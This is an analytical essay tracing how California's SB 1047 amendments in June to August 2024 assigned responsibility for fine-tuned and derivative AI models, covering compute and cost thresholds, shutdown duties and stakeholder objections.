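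The June 5 amendment replaced "a person" with "nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster". This resolved the concern about the laptop but left doubt about a hospital that downloads a model and runs it on a large commercial cloud, because the cloud operator has custody of that computer. The June 5 text also excluded models that people received under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. This seems to mean a standard public licence that anyone can accept, which would cover most downloaded weights. CalChamber, quoted in the privacy committee's analysis, found the exclusion "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and insufficient.

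The privacy committee agreed that the definition needed work, calling it "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community". Its rewrite, which appeared in the June 20 text, required developers to be able to stop only the derivatives under their control. The committee explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs the model rather than into the model itself, which meant that switching off their own servers would be enough.

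Y Combinator's letter objecting to a "kill switch" became public at almost the same time. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), a political newsletter of June 21, reported that Y Combinator had sent the letter to the chairs of the Assembly's privacy and judiciary committees. Wiener replied on July 1 that the phrase was "evocative but misleading". He said the bill had never required developers to control other people's copies, and that the amendment had made this "crystal clear". He was right about the June 20 text, but his account of the earlier versions was too generous.

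a16z was not satisfied. It observed on August 2 that in the new definition the words "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives only, and concluded that a developer still had to be able to shut down every covered model, whoever controlled it. The firm was right about the grammar, but it overlooked another definition. From June 20, an unmodified copy of a covered model was itself a covered model derivative, and so was a copy with a small modification. Anything a stranger downloads is a copy. The shutdown duty therefore did not reach it unless the developer controlled it.

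The firm also argued that every developer would have to install a kill switch, because nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered. But coverage depended on compute and cost, which a developer can work out in advance. The firm warned that hackers could exploit kill switches as they exploit backdoors in encryption. That would be a serious risk if the switch had to be distributed with the weights, but the committee's version did not require this.

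Howard objected to requiring a shutdown capability during training, because he saw a model in training as only a set of numbers under revision. He allowed one exception, for a developer that connects an unfinished model to outside systems to test it. The amendments did not meet his objection, since the June 20 definition of shutdown still included stopping training.

Some critics continued to believe that SB 1047 required a kill switch for open models after the wording that had encouraged this belief was gone. In an August 7 letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model if its developer "could pull the plug at any time". This was wrong for downloaded weights. TIME reported around the same time that some critics still thought the bill required a kill switch, even though the current version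 exempted models outside the original developer's control.

Lofgren's worry does apply to businesses that rent access to a model on the developer's servers. a16z pointed out that under the bill, the Attorney General could ask a court to order a full shutdown, which would cut off these customers even if they had done nothing wrong. The privacy committee noted that this remedy was available only after actual harm or under an imminent threat to public safety. A business that had downloaded the weights would have been safer from such an order than these customers.

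### The Chamber of Progress and the advantage of building on others

Most critics thought the bill was too hard on companies whose models other people modify. But in March, the Chamber of Progress (2024) argued that the exemption for derivatives in the February version helped the largest of those companies.

It expected application developers to pay for this in the end, because competition between models keeps their costs down. The Chamber wanted any regulation to "apply fairly across approaches".

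In the same letter, it criticized the rule on capabilities that appear only after outside experts fine-tune a model, which it thought forced developers to consider increasingly far-fetched "what if" scenarios. Together, the two complaints point to a law that shifts some responsibility from original developers to those who modify their models.

The argument about competition was strong against the Senate drafts, which exempted even unlimited retraining. The June amendments ended that exemption for the heaviest retraining. Smaller changes remained exempt, but the effect on competition was probably modest. A startup that trained a model below 10^26 FLOP had no duties, and one that trained a larger model had the same duties as an incumbent training its next one. The incumbent would still find those duties easier to meet, as a16z argued in August when it wrote that large software companies have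 "armies of lawyers" while startups must pay outside counsel.

No supporter seems to have answered the Chamber's point about competition. Besides the pricing rules, the sponsors' website listed a public computing cluster called CalCompute as help for small companies, and the Chamber praised that too. These measures could make it cheaper to train a new model, but they didn't change the distinction between new models and derivatives.

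Engine (2024), a nonprofit that represents startups, revived the argument on August 6, warning that the bill would create "regulatory moats" and push startups away from training their own models. Part of its case was out of date, because it objected to a requirement that developers make a "safety determination" before training, which the Assembly had removed in June. But developers still needed a safety protocol before training.

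Engine also feared that the bill might regulate the fine-tuning that lets startups avoid the cost of training a model, so it wanted neither group to have new duties. The Chamber's demand for equal treatment was harder to reconcile with the interests of small companies, because a law that regulates new frontier models can treat derivatives equally only by also regulating the people who make them.

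### Would a fine-tuner become a regulated developer?

Startups and academics had feared this since the spring. Wiener tried to reassure them in his May letter that "no garage startups or teenagers tinkering with open model weights" would have to do anything. He said he was considering changes to the definitions to make this clearer.

The June amendments made it clearer to almost everyone who was responsible for a fine-tuned model, but they also classified fine-tuners who used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP as developers. Wiener's July letter described this correctly once, mentioning both the $100 million condition and "massive amounts of compute significantly finetuning a model", but elsewhere it said that only models costing more than $100 million to train were covered.

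a16z seized on the second statement. The July text covered large fine-tuning jobs whatever they cost, so on this point the firm was right. It then went much further and claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because the definition of a covered model derivative had no minimum. This was a misreading. The duties fell on developers, and the text defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with enough compute to reach the threshold. A startup that made a small change had produced a derivative and was not a developer.

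The firm also argued that the threshold would soon apply to many companies. It counted at least three models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, up from none 16 months earlier, and cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. But its figures were for initial training, which had a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The lower threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 FLOP.

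In a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, Midha, a partner at the firm, asked whether the cost of the base model counts towards the $100 million when a startup fine-tunes someone else's model. The June 5 text did not specify. The June 20 text made the question less important by giving fine-tuning its own test, which counted only the compute used for the fine-tuning.

From 2027, the Frontier Model Division could change both compute thresholds by regulation. a16z wrote that the bill put no "guardrails" on this power. The privacy committee had described several limits. A new threshold had to reflect technical developments, scientific literature and accepted standards, and it had to apply to the models that posed the greatest risk. The Division also could not change the $100 million condition. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face worried that computing would advance so fast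 that startups and universities would soon pass the existing thresholds. They wanted clear statutory requirements for regular updates.

The $100 million condition addressed most of this concern for anyone training a model from scratch. Even if cheaper computing let a university afford 10^26 FLOP, the law would not cover the university unless the compute cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuners had no such protection in the July text. Lee estimated that 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $100 million in 2024, which puts 3 × 10^25 FLOP at about $30 million. That was far more than most startups and academics could afford at the time, but the price would fall, and the Division could also lower the threshold.

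## June and July 2024: a threshold moves responsibility to the modifier

The bill reached the Assembly on May 22 with no limit on how far someone could change a model before it stopped being a derivative. Wiener added one on June 5, before any Assembly committee had heard the bill. The legislative history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists that day's changes as "author's amendments", meaning they came from him. On June 18, he agreed to replace it with a different limit.

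### The 25 percent clause

The June 5 amendment kept the definition of a derivative model but added an exception. The bill had always excluded "entirely independently trained" models. It now also excluded a model "fine-tuned using a quantity of computing power greater than 25 percent" of the compute used to train the original.

When fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, a modifier could apply this rule by counting tokens. Training and fine-tuning both take about 6 × parameters × tokens, and the number of parameters is the same in both, so it cancels:

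fine-tuning compute ÷ original compute ≈ fine-tuning tokens ÷ original tokens

For a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, the threshold is 4.25 trillion tokens of fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of clinical notes would need 42,500 times as many tokens to reach the threshold.

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the clause "The Big Fix" and wrote that it was essentially the change he had suggested. He thought it dealt with the biggest defect of the Senate version, its lack of any limit on retraining. He disliked other parts of the June 5 amendments, above all the new $100 million condition.

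Mowshowitz argued that when a modifier uses less compute than the threshold, the original developer has done most of the work and should bear the consequences. This is a good reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't justify setting it at 25 percent. If a modifier adds 26 percent of the original compute, the original developer has supplied 79 percent of the total. The figure is easier to defend as a guess at how much retraining an original developer can reasonably anticipate, and Mowshowitz was willing to negotiate over it.

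He was less willing to accept that any amount of fine-tuning should end the original developer's responsibility. He thought this would amount to having no rules for open models, because the developer could add safeguards that are trivial to undo.

Wiener gave a more general explanation, quoted in MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, that the bill focused on "the well-resourced developers of the largest and most powerful frontier models". The clause fits that aim because a quarter of the compute for the smallest covered model is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $25 million at Timothy Lee's estimate of the 2024 price.

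### The duty to disclose

Modifiers can't calculate 25 percent of a model's original training compute without knowing the total, and AI companies don't always publish it. The June 5 text therefore gave the original developer a new duty. If it provided a model in a form that others could fine-tune, it had to give them enough information to determine whether they had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz summarised this as telling people how many FLOP the training took so that they could divide by four.

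A company could not have kept its total secret by announcing only the threshold, since anyone could multiply the threshold by four to get the total. It might have been able to disclose a token count instead. The duty applied to companies that sold fine-tuning on their own servers as well as those that published weights, so it would have covered some of the most secretive developers.

However, it applied only to the original developer of a covered model without a limited duty exemption. Someone who fine-tuned an exempt model, or one below the bill's threshold, had no right to the information. A modifier who stayed below 25 percent and republished the result also did not have to tell the next person how much fine-tuning it had done.

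### What the clause left open

The bill's main duties applied to a covered model that was not a derivative. Passing the 25 percent threshold ended a model's status as a derivative, but the June 5 text had no provision making the model covered as a result. It still defined a covered model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP, but now also required that this compute cost more than $100 million.

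Suppose a startup takes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 4 × 10^25, or 33 percent of the original amount. If the original training counts, the new model's total is 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so it is covered and the startup has every duty in the bill. If only the startup's own training counts, 4 × 10^25 is too little for the model to be covered. The startup has no duties, and the original developer has none for this version either, because the new model no longer counts as a derivative.

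On that narrower reading, the gap would have existed for any original model trained with less than 4 × 10^26 FLOP, since a quarter of that is 10^26. That range probably included most of the first models the bill would have covered. A court would more likely have counted all the training, because the definition applied regardless of who had done it. Mowshowitz assumed that responsibility passed to the modifier, but a rule meant to settle who is responsible should have been explicit about this.

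Counting all the training causes a smaller problem just below the threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is not covered. If someone adds 1.5 × 10^25, the total is 1.05 × 10^26, enough for a covered model. But the addition is 17 percent of the original, so the result is a derivative and its maker is exempt. The original's publisher never had a covered model, so nobody has to test the new one.

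The text also did not define "original model", which matters when several people modify a model in turn. Suppose a lab publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. One startup fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25 and republishes it, and another does the same to the startup's version. There are at least three ways to apply the clause:

| Way of counting | Second startup's percentage | Who is responsible |
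|---|---|---|
| All fine-tuning, against the lab's model | 40 | The second startup |
| Its own fine-tuning, against the lab's model | 20 | The lab |
| Its own fine-tuning, against the version it started from | 17 | The lab, presumably |

The first method makes the second startup responsible for a model to which it contributed a seventh of the compute. The second startup also could not have used this method reliably, because the first startup did not have to disclose its share. The last method lets a model's total compute grow indefinitely without any modifier reaching the threshold. If four successive modifiers each add 24 percent to what they received, the final model has about 2.4 times the lab's original compute, and the lab is still responsible for it.

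Timing was also a problem because the bill's first duties fell due before training. A modifier that planned to add 20 percent and then decided to continue past 25 percent would have been late with its safety protocol as soon as it crossed the threshold. One of the spring proposals had applied the cutoff to compute that a new developer planned to use as well as compute it had already used, but the June 5 clause left out planned compute. Mowshowitz also wanted the bill to clarify that "fine-tuning" included further training in the style of the original run. The bill's definition, training on new data after initial training has finished, probably covered that already.

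### The privacy committee's fixed number

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on June 18. Its staff analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), includes a marked-up text of the amendments the committee wanted. Wiener accepted them in his opening statement, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The committee approved the bill 8 to 0, and the June 20 version included the amendments.

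The committee removed the 25 percent exception and added a second way for a model to be covered. A model trained from scratch still had to use more than 10^26 FLOP, at a cost above $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model was now also covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This settled the main uncertainty in the June 5 text, because the definition of a covered model now included these fine-tuned models.

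Everything below the threshold became a "covered model derivative", a category that included an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy combined with other software, a copy modified in ways unrelated to fine-tuning, and a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Only fine-tuning could move responsibility away from the original developer. If another company spent $200 million connecting a model to tools and building software around it, the original developer would still answer for the result.

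Summaries of the bill published in July by two law firms, Orrick (2024) and Foley & Lardner (2024), described the fine-tuning threshold as 3 × 10^25 FLOP, with no cost condition. Foley & Lardner also noted that the ban on using a dangerous model mentioned only commercial and public use, so it was unclear how the ban affected companies that used a model in-house. A modifier above the threshold might well be such a company, for example a bank that retrains a model for its own analysts. The bank would still have had to write a protocol before training the model and assess the model before using it.

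The committee also rewrote the definition of "developer". The old one covered anyone who created, owned or had responsibility for a model, but excluded several groups, including "a computing cluster". The committee asked whether OpenAI could escape the bill by buying a cluster and using it only to train its next model. It wanted a definition that focused on people in a position to comply. A developer was now someone who "performs the initial training of a covered model", either by training one or by fine-tuning an existing covered model with enough compute.

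The bill called fine-tuning "initial training" because its first duties fell due before a developer initially trained a covered model. A company planning a large fine-tuning job therefore had to write its protocol before starting. Someone who made a smaller change was not a developer, so the rule on publishing prices could no longer apply to them, as a strict reading would have allowed in the spring.

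The new definitions also closed a gap for large training runs that started from a small model. If a company took a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and trained it for another 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the Senate drafts treated the result as an exempt derivative. Under the June 20 text, only a copy of a covered model could be a derivative, so the company's model was covered because of its own training run, and the company was its developer.

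The committee deleted the disclosure duty, which a fixed compute threshold made largely unnecessary, and the requirement that original developers provide "reasonable requirements to developers of derivative models". An original developer could still put conditions in a licence if it considered them a reasonable safeguard, but the bill no longer required this. A modifier who used 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore had all the duties under the bill, but would have had none at 2.9 × 10^25.

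Those duties were heavier in one respect than on June 5, because the committee abolished the limited duty exemption. A modifier above the threshold could no longer avoid most of the duties by showing that its model was harmless. The committee accepted CalChamber's catch-22 complaint, and also thought it made little sense to treat large models as inherently risky and then exempt some of them completely.

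The state would have relied mainly on the operators of large computing clusters to find such modifiers. Operators would have had to identify customers who used enough compute "to train a covered model". Since 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning could now produce a covered model, they would probably have had to keep records from that lower threshold. The smallest cluster covered by the bill, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, would reach it in about three and a half days at full speed.

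CalChamber's Ronak Daylami told the committee that these were the most substantial changes to the bill so far but did little to ease her group's main concerns. She called the thresholds for covered models "arbitrary" and objected that developers remained liable for misuse by others although they were only one part of the value chain. The amendments did give duties to modifiers, another part of that chain, but only to those who could spend roughly $30 million on compute.

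A witness from a San Diego company that forecasts local weather for farmers spoke for the much larger group of modifiers below the threshold. He said small companies customise and improve the software they get from big ones. He conceded that the bill would not cover his own model, but he feared that somebody else's misuse could get the large model his company built on shut down. A threshold for modifiers could not address that fear, which was about the law's effect on his supplier.

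### The developer's own copy

The committee also meant its new definition of a derivative to close a loophole. The June 5 text, like every earlier version, counted an unmodified copy as a derivative and exempted derivatives from most duties, but it did not require that the copy belong to someone else. The committee concluded that a developer could train a model, copy it unchanged to different hardware, and claim that the copy was exempt.

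The loophole was probably narrower than this. The developer would have had to write a protocol before training the original. The duties before release fell on the developer of "the nonderivative version of the covered model", and a company doesn't stop being that developer when it makes a copy. Still, every release of a model involves copying it, so any developer facing a lawsuit could have tried to argue from this wording.

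The committee made developers responsible for both covered models and covered model derivatives. To limit paperwork, it did not require a developer who had certified a covered model to certify each derivative separately. For example, a company that released chat and coding versions of one model would need only one certificate, provided it had made each version with a small amount of fine-tuning.

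The rule applied equally to the original developer and to anyone else who fine-tuned a covered model. If the original developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more to fine-tune its own covered model, the result would have been a new covered model. The developer would have had to prepare a protocol for that model and certify it separately, although responsibility would have stayed with the same company.

### The committee's doubts about its own line

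The committee proposed the new threshold and, in the same analysis, wrote that it had a "serious issue". The threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP is nearly a third of the compute needed to train the smallest covered model, which is just over 10^26 FLOP. The original developer had to vouch for its model under any fine-tuning up to that amount, and the committee was not sure that anyone could.

It illustrated the problem with GPT-4. According to leaked specifications, which the committee warned might not be reliable, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance for customers stated that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. At about 2,048 tokens each, 100 examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens:

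13,000,000,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 65,000,000

The original training used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many as a 200,000-token fine-tuning job that can visibly change the model. The bill's threshold, at 30 percent of the original training, is 3.9 trillion tokens, about 20 million times as many as that job.

The comparison is a good argument against the idea that a model stays essentially the same until fine-tuning reaches the threshold. It doesn't show that 200,000 tokens can make a safe model dangerous, because a change in behaviour may only be a change in tone or format. How much fine-tuning it takes to create or uncover a dangerous ability is an empirical question, and most of the relevant evidence came later. The committee also overstated the duty when it wrote of "guaranteeing" a model's safety, since the bill required only reasonable assurance.

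The committee expected better evidence to emerge on how much initial training gives a model harmful abilities and how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe. It therefore proposed that the Frontier Model Division update both thresholds by January 1, 2027, and annually after that. Under the June 5 text, the Division would only have issued guidance on whether a model was covered. The new power to issue regulations would let it change who was covered. If it missed the deadline, the original thresholds would stay in force until it acted.

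The Division had to consider how much compute had gone into covered models identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable a critical harm, any similar federal thresholds, and advice from academics, industry and the open-source community. The committee could imagine reasons to lower or raise the threshold for initial training. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day be capable of a critical harm, and the European Union had already set a comparable threshold at that level. But models trained with 10^26 FLOP might also prove harmless, in which case testing them all would waste the Division's time.

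Because the Division would now decide whom the law covered, the committee placed it under a five-member board. One of the governor's three appointees had to come from the open-source community. Daylami still objected to the Division's expanded power.

An adjustable threshold makes sense for initial training, where the risks are uncertain. If smaller models turn out to be dangerous, the state can lower the threshold and their developers will have to test them. Adjusting the threshold works much less well for fine-tuning, because there it also determines who is responsible. Suppose the Division learned that fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens could make a safe model unsafe and lowered the threshold to match. For a model with a trillion weights, the new threshold would be about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. Hobbyists who fine-tuned a covered model over a weekend would then have to write safety protocols, and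 the original developer would no longer be responsible for the changes that had caused the concern.

If the Division instead raised the threshold, original developers would have to vouch for their models under even heavier retraining. The committee wanted one number to mark both the point at which a model becomes unsafe and the point at which responsibility should shift. There is no reason to expect these points to coincide. When a model becomes unsafe depends on how models learn, but when responsibility should shift also depends on who can afford to run tests and whom the state can find.

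### The ratio and the fixed number compared

The June 5 and June 20 rules set the same threshold for an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, because a quarter of that is 3 × 10^25. For larger models, the thresholds diverge quickly.

| Original training compute (FLOP) | Line under the 25 percent rule (FLOP) | Fixed line as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 30 percent |
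| 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 25 percent |
| 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 7.5 percent |
| 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 percent |
| 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 0.3 percent |

Under the percentage threshold, the larger the original model, the more compute a modifier could use without taking on duties under the bill. Someone could have fine-tuned a 10^27 FLOP model with 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have cost about $240 million at 2024 prices, and had no duties. A company that used the same compute to train a new model would have been covered, because it would have used more than twice the threshold for new models. One of the spring proposals had avoided this by moving responsibility to the modifier at 25 percent of the original training compute or at 10^26 FLOP, whichever was lower, but the June 5 text adopted only the percentage.

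The ratio also made a company's duties depend on which model it fine-tuned. Fine-tuning with 5 × 10^25 FLOP takes 33 percent of the compute used to train a 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP model, but only 5 percent of that used to train a 10^27 FLOP model. The company could have avoided responsibility by building on the larger and probably more capable model. Under the fixed rule, it is responsible in both cases.

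The fixed threshold has the opposite weakness. If the original model took 10^27 FLOP to train, a modifier who adds 3 percent more compute becomes responsible for the entire model, including abilities that came from the original training. Larger models also reach the threshold after fewer tokens of fine-tuning, because each token takes more compute to process. A model with ten trillion weights would reach it after 500 billion tokens, a tenth of what a model with one trillion weights needs. If frontier models had kept growing and the threshold had stayed the same, more modifications would have crossed it.

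The fixed rule therefore became better for original developers than the percentage rule as models grew. The developer of a 10^27 FLOP model had to anticipate fine-tuning that used up to 3 percent of the original training compute, instead of 25 percent. Developers remained responsible for fine-tuning that used little compute under both rules, so the change did not help a publisher whose main worry was that strangers would remove a model's refusals.

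### Why a number replaced the ratio

The committee gave reasons for changing the definition of a developer, making the thresholds adjustable and closing the copying loophole, but not for replacing 25 percent with 3 × 10^25. The committee never mentions the 25 percent rule in its commentary. The rule appears only as deleted wording in the bill text at the end of the analysis. Wiener did not discuss the change in his opening statement at the hearing either.

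He did explain why the bill had a limit. In August he told TechCrunch, as quoted in Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, that he had made earlier changes "to accommodate the unique needs of the open-source community". In early September, MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported his view that developers are not responsible if someone turns their open model into what is effectively a different one. Both statements would justify a ratio as easily as a fixed number. The second is also a loose description of the rule, because a small amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behavior considerably and still leave the original developer responsible.

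The most likely reason for the switch is that a modifier can check a fixed number against its own compute use, without the original developer's figures. The committee removed the disclosure duty in the same set of amendments, which supports this explanation. Developers who regard their training compute as a trade secret would have welcomed the deletion, though the analysis does not report that any asked for it.

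The figure of 3 × 10^25 looks like a conversion of the old rule. It is 25 percent of 1.2 × 10^26 and 30 percent of 10^26, so the drafters may have taken roughly a quarter of the compute of a model just above the bill's threshold and rounded. They may also have wanted to catch very expensive retraining of very large models, which the ratio would have missed. The analysis confirms neither guess.

A fixed number also removed the need to decide which model in a chain was the original, but it did not settle whether fine-tuning by different people adds up. If two startups in turn each fine-tune a covered model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the final copy has received 4 × 10^25, which is too much for a derivative, but neither startup has used enough compute to be the new model's developer. Read literally, the June 20 text could produce a covered model with no developer. Because the disclosure duty was gone,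 the second startup also could not require the first to tell it what fine-tuning it had done.

Deliberately splitting a large job would have been riskier, because the bill's definition of a "person" included a group of people acting in concert. Partners who divided the work could therefore count as a single developer, though strangers who happened to build on each other's work would not.

### The July 3 text

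The privacy committee had reserved the enforcement provisions for further work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which approved the bill 9 to 1 on July 2. The California Legislature's July 3 text did not alter the fine-tuning threshold or the definition of a derivative, but several of its changes affected the consequences of being responsible for a modified model.

A new exception applied to harms caused by a covered model combined with other software, "including other models". Such a harm no longer counted as a critical harm if the covered model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause it. This addressed a concern from the spring that someone might combine a safe model with a dangerous one and leave the safe model's developer responsible. It also helped address the complaint that a developer would be liable if a criminal added a malware link to an ordinary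 email its model had generated.

The exception did not cover fine-tuning. If someone used 10^24 FLOP to teach a harmless model a dangerous skill, the model's original developer could not use the exception to argue that the skill came entirely from the modifier. The developer could still argue that the risk was not unreasonable when it released the model.

The July version also narrowed the exception for publicly accessible information by requiring that the information be accessible "from sources other than a covered model". In June, the privacy committee had pointed out that information found online might itself have come from an advanced AI model. Under the new wording, a company could not excuse its model's dangerous instructions by showing that another company's downloadable covered model gave the same ones.

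The July 3 text added a provision on contracts that closed off a way around the threshold. Without it, an original developer might have published its weights under a licence that made every modifier pay for any liability the developer incurred under the bill. The provision voided such terms if the developer demanded them in exchange for access to its products. The text also required courts to disregard corporate structures that affiliated companies had set up purposely and unreasonably to avoid liability. This would have discouraged a company from dividing one large fine-tuning job among its subsidiaries.

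Modifiers above the threshold, like all other developers, gained one practical concession in July. The June 20 text would have required them, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. The July version required a yearly independent audit instead, so they could release a model without waiting for an auditor's approval.

The penalties remained harder to apply to a modifier than to an original developer. The maximum for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the compute "used to train the covered model", but the text did not specify whether a modifier's penalty should count the original training. If a company spent $30 million fine-tuning a model that had cost someone else $120 million to train, the maximum could be $3 million or $15 million.

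## August 2024: a ten-million-dollar minimum for fine-tuners

Under the July text, cheaper compute or a lower threshold set by the Frontier Model Division could turn a startup that fine-tuned models into a regulated developer. On August 15, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill 11 to 3 with amendments addressing both possibilities. The amendments appeared in the printed text on August 19 and 22.

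Wiener told KQED that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and the governor while California faced a massive budget deficit. That explains well why he dropped the Division, a new office the state would have had to fund, but it explains less about the three changes concerning modified models. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, gave reasons for those three changes in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

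### The cost floor

The first change added a cost condition to the fine-tuning threshold. A modifier now became a developer only if its fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and that compute cost more than $10 million. Calvin called the dollar figure "permanent" because no government agency could change it. The Government Operations Agency, which took over the Division's power to adjust thresholds, could change only the compute figure, and only with the approval of a nine-member board on which the open-source community had a seat.

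The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), adjusted the $10 million minimum for inflation every year from 2026, and the Legislature could always have changed it by passing another law. But a startup that spent $5 million on fine-tuning compute no longer had to watch for new regulations.

The $10 million minimum would have exempted almost no one in 2024, because reaching the compute threshold already cost about $30 million by Timothy Lee's estimate. If the threshold stayed at 3 × 10^25 operations, the minimum would start to matter once compute prices had fallen by two thirds, as the table shows.

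| Price of 10^26 FLOP | Compute that $10 million buys | Fine-tuning needed to become a developer |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing $30 million |
| $33 million | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | About 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing $10 million |
| $10 million | 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP, costing over $10 million |

In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz expected the price to fall that far by January 2027, when the agency could first change the compute threshold. If he was right, raising the threshold could still have excused more modifiers, but lowering it would have had no effect. If prices had stayed at their 2024 level, lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would have brought in modifiers who spent between $10 million and $30 million.

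The $10 million floor could leave original developers responsible for models that others had heavily modified, a problem its supporters did not discuss. Suppose a company publishes a model in 2024 after training it with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for $120 million. If compute later becomes ten times cheaper, someone else could spend less than $10 million to fine-tune the model with almost 10^26 FLOP, more than 80 percent of the original amount. The original developer would still be responsible for the fine-tuned model. Under the 25 percent rule of June 5, its responsibility would have ended after much less fine-tuning.

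The $10 million minimum also counted only compute, valued at average cloud prices when the fine-tuning began. A company that paid experts $50 million to write training data and used $2 million of compute would not have been a developer. One of the spring proposals had counted all spending for this reason.

### Counting only one's own fine-tuning

The second change dealt with models that several developers work on in turn. Calvin pointed out that an open-source model may have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release. If that earlier fine-tuning counted toward the threshold, a startup could cross it without knowing. The June amendments had made this more likely by removing the original developer's duty to disclose its training compute.

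Under the August rule, a modifier had obligations only if its own fine-tuning reached the threshold. A company that downloaded a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP of earlier fine-tuning and added another 2 × 10^25 would not be a developer, and it could check this from its own computing bills alone.

The obvious way to evade such a rule is to split one large job among several companies. Calvin answered that "common law legal standards" would prevent people from coordinating their runs this way, but he did not name the standards. He could have cited the bill's definition of a "person", which already covered partners acting in concert, though the Attorney General might have struggled to prove an informal plan.

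### Harms the developer caused or materially enabled

The third change benefited the original developer. The July text excluded some harms resulting from a covered model combined with other software, but not harms resulting from a fine-tuned model. The August text added a general exclusion for any harm that the developer had not "caused or materially enabled" by creating, storing, using or releasing a model or derivative.

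Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who turns a safe covered model into a highly dangerous one. If the bad actor could have made a dangerous model from scratch just as easily, and the developer's model did not help, the developer would not be responsible under ordinary tort law. According to Calvin, the amendment only made clear that the bill did not override this principle.

The example applies to few modifiers, because training a comparable model from scratch would cost more than $100 million and only someone very rich could do it "just as easily". Someone with $5 million who teaches a harmless covered model to design pathogens could not have started from nothing. That person got most of what they needed from the published weights, which is a strong argument that the release materially enabled the harm. The original developer would then have to rely on the defence that it took reasonable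 care and that the risk did not look unreasonable at release.

A developer might also argue that the attacker would otherwise have used another company's model. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. Under that test, a second downloadable model of equal ability could excuse the publisher of the first. The bill's exclusion for public information blocked this kind of argument because it did not treat information available only from other covered models as public. The new exclusion had no such limit. But a court might have decided that a company can materially enable a harm even when the attacker had an alternative, because the bill's wording was "caused or materially enabled", not just "caused".

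Because the exclusion was part of the definition of critical harm, it also narrowed what a developer had to do before release. The developer's tests and safeguards needed to address only harms that its own conduct would cause or materially enable.

The drafters also relaxed the standard for that work from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", the usual test in negligence cases. A court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how thoroughly it had investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. That comparison could help a developer that published its weights if it tested for malicious fine-tuning as carefully as its competitors did, but it could also hurt the developer, because competitors that keep their weights private have safeguards it can't copy.

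A developer could now face civil penalties for breaking its safety duties only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could still seek a court order before any harm occurred, but the bill no longer listed full shutdown and deletion among the remedies. This partly addressed the fear that a court would shut down a model on which other businesses had built their products, although a court could still grant other relief it considered appropriate.

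### Who asked for what

The $10 million figure appears in a letter that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, on July 23. Anthropic (2024) asked for a "more objective and predictable threshold" at which a fine-tuned model would count as a new one. It proposed $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, and said that fine-tuning on this scale was rare, so the rule would limit the bill's burdens to larger companies.

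The drafters adopted Anthropic's $10 million figure but not its percentage, and they kept the compute threshold. For a base model that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's threshold would have been $100 million, so a modifier who spent $50 million fine-tuning it would have had no duties. Under the August text, the same modifier would have been a developer at 2024 compute prices. The percentage would also have brought back the main difficulty of the June 5 rule, which was that a modifier needed to know what the original model cost.

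Anthropic's proposal was stricter for smaller models. Its letter does not mention a compute condition for fine-tuners, and if the dollar test was meant to replace that condition, someone who spent $20 million fine-tuning a $120 million model would have become a developer. The August text would not have covered that person until compute became cheap enough for $20 million to buy the required amount. Anthropic also wanted the Government Operations Agency to be able to raise the threshold for covered models but not lower it, while the final text let the agency move the compute figures in either direction.

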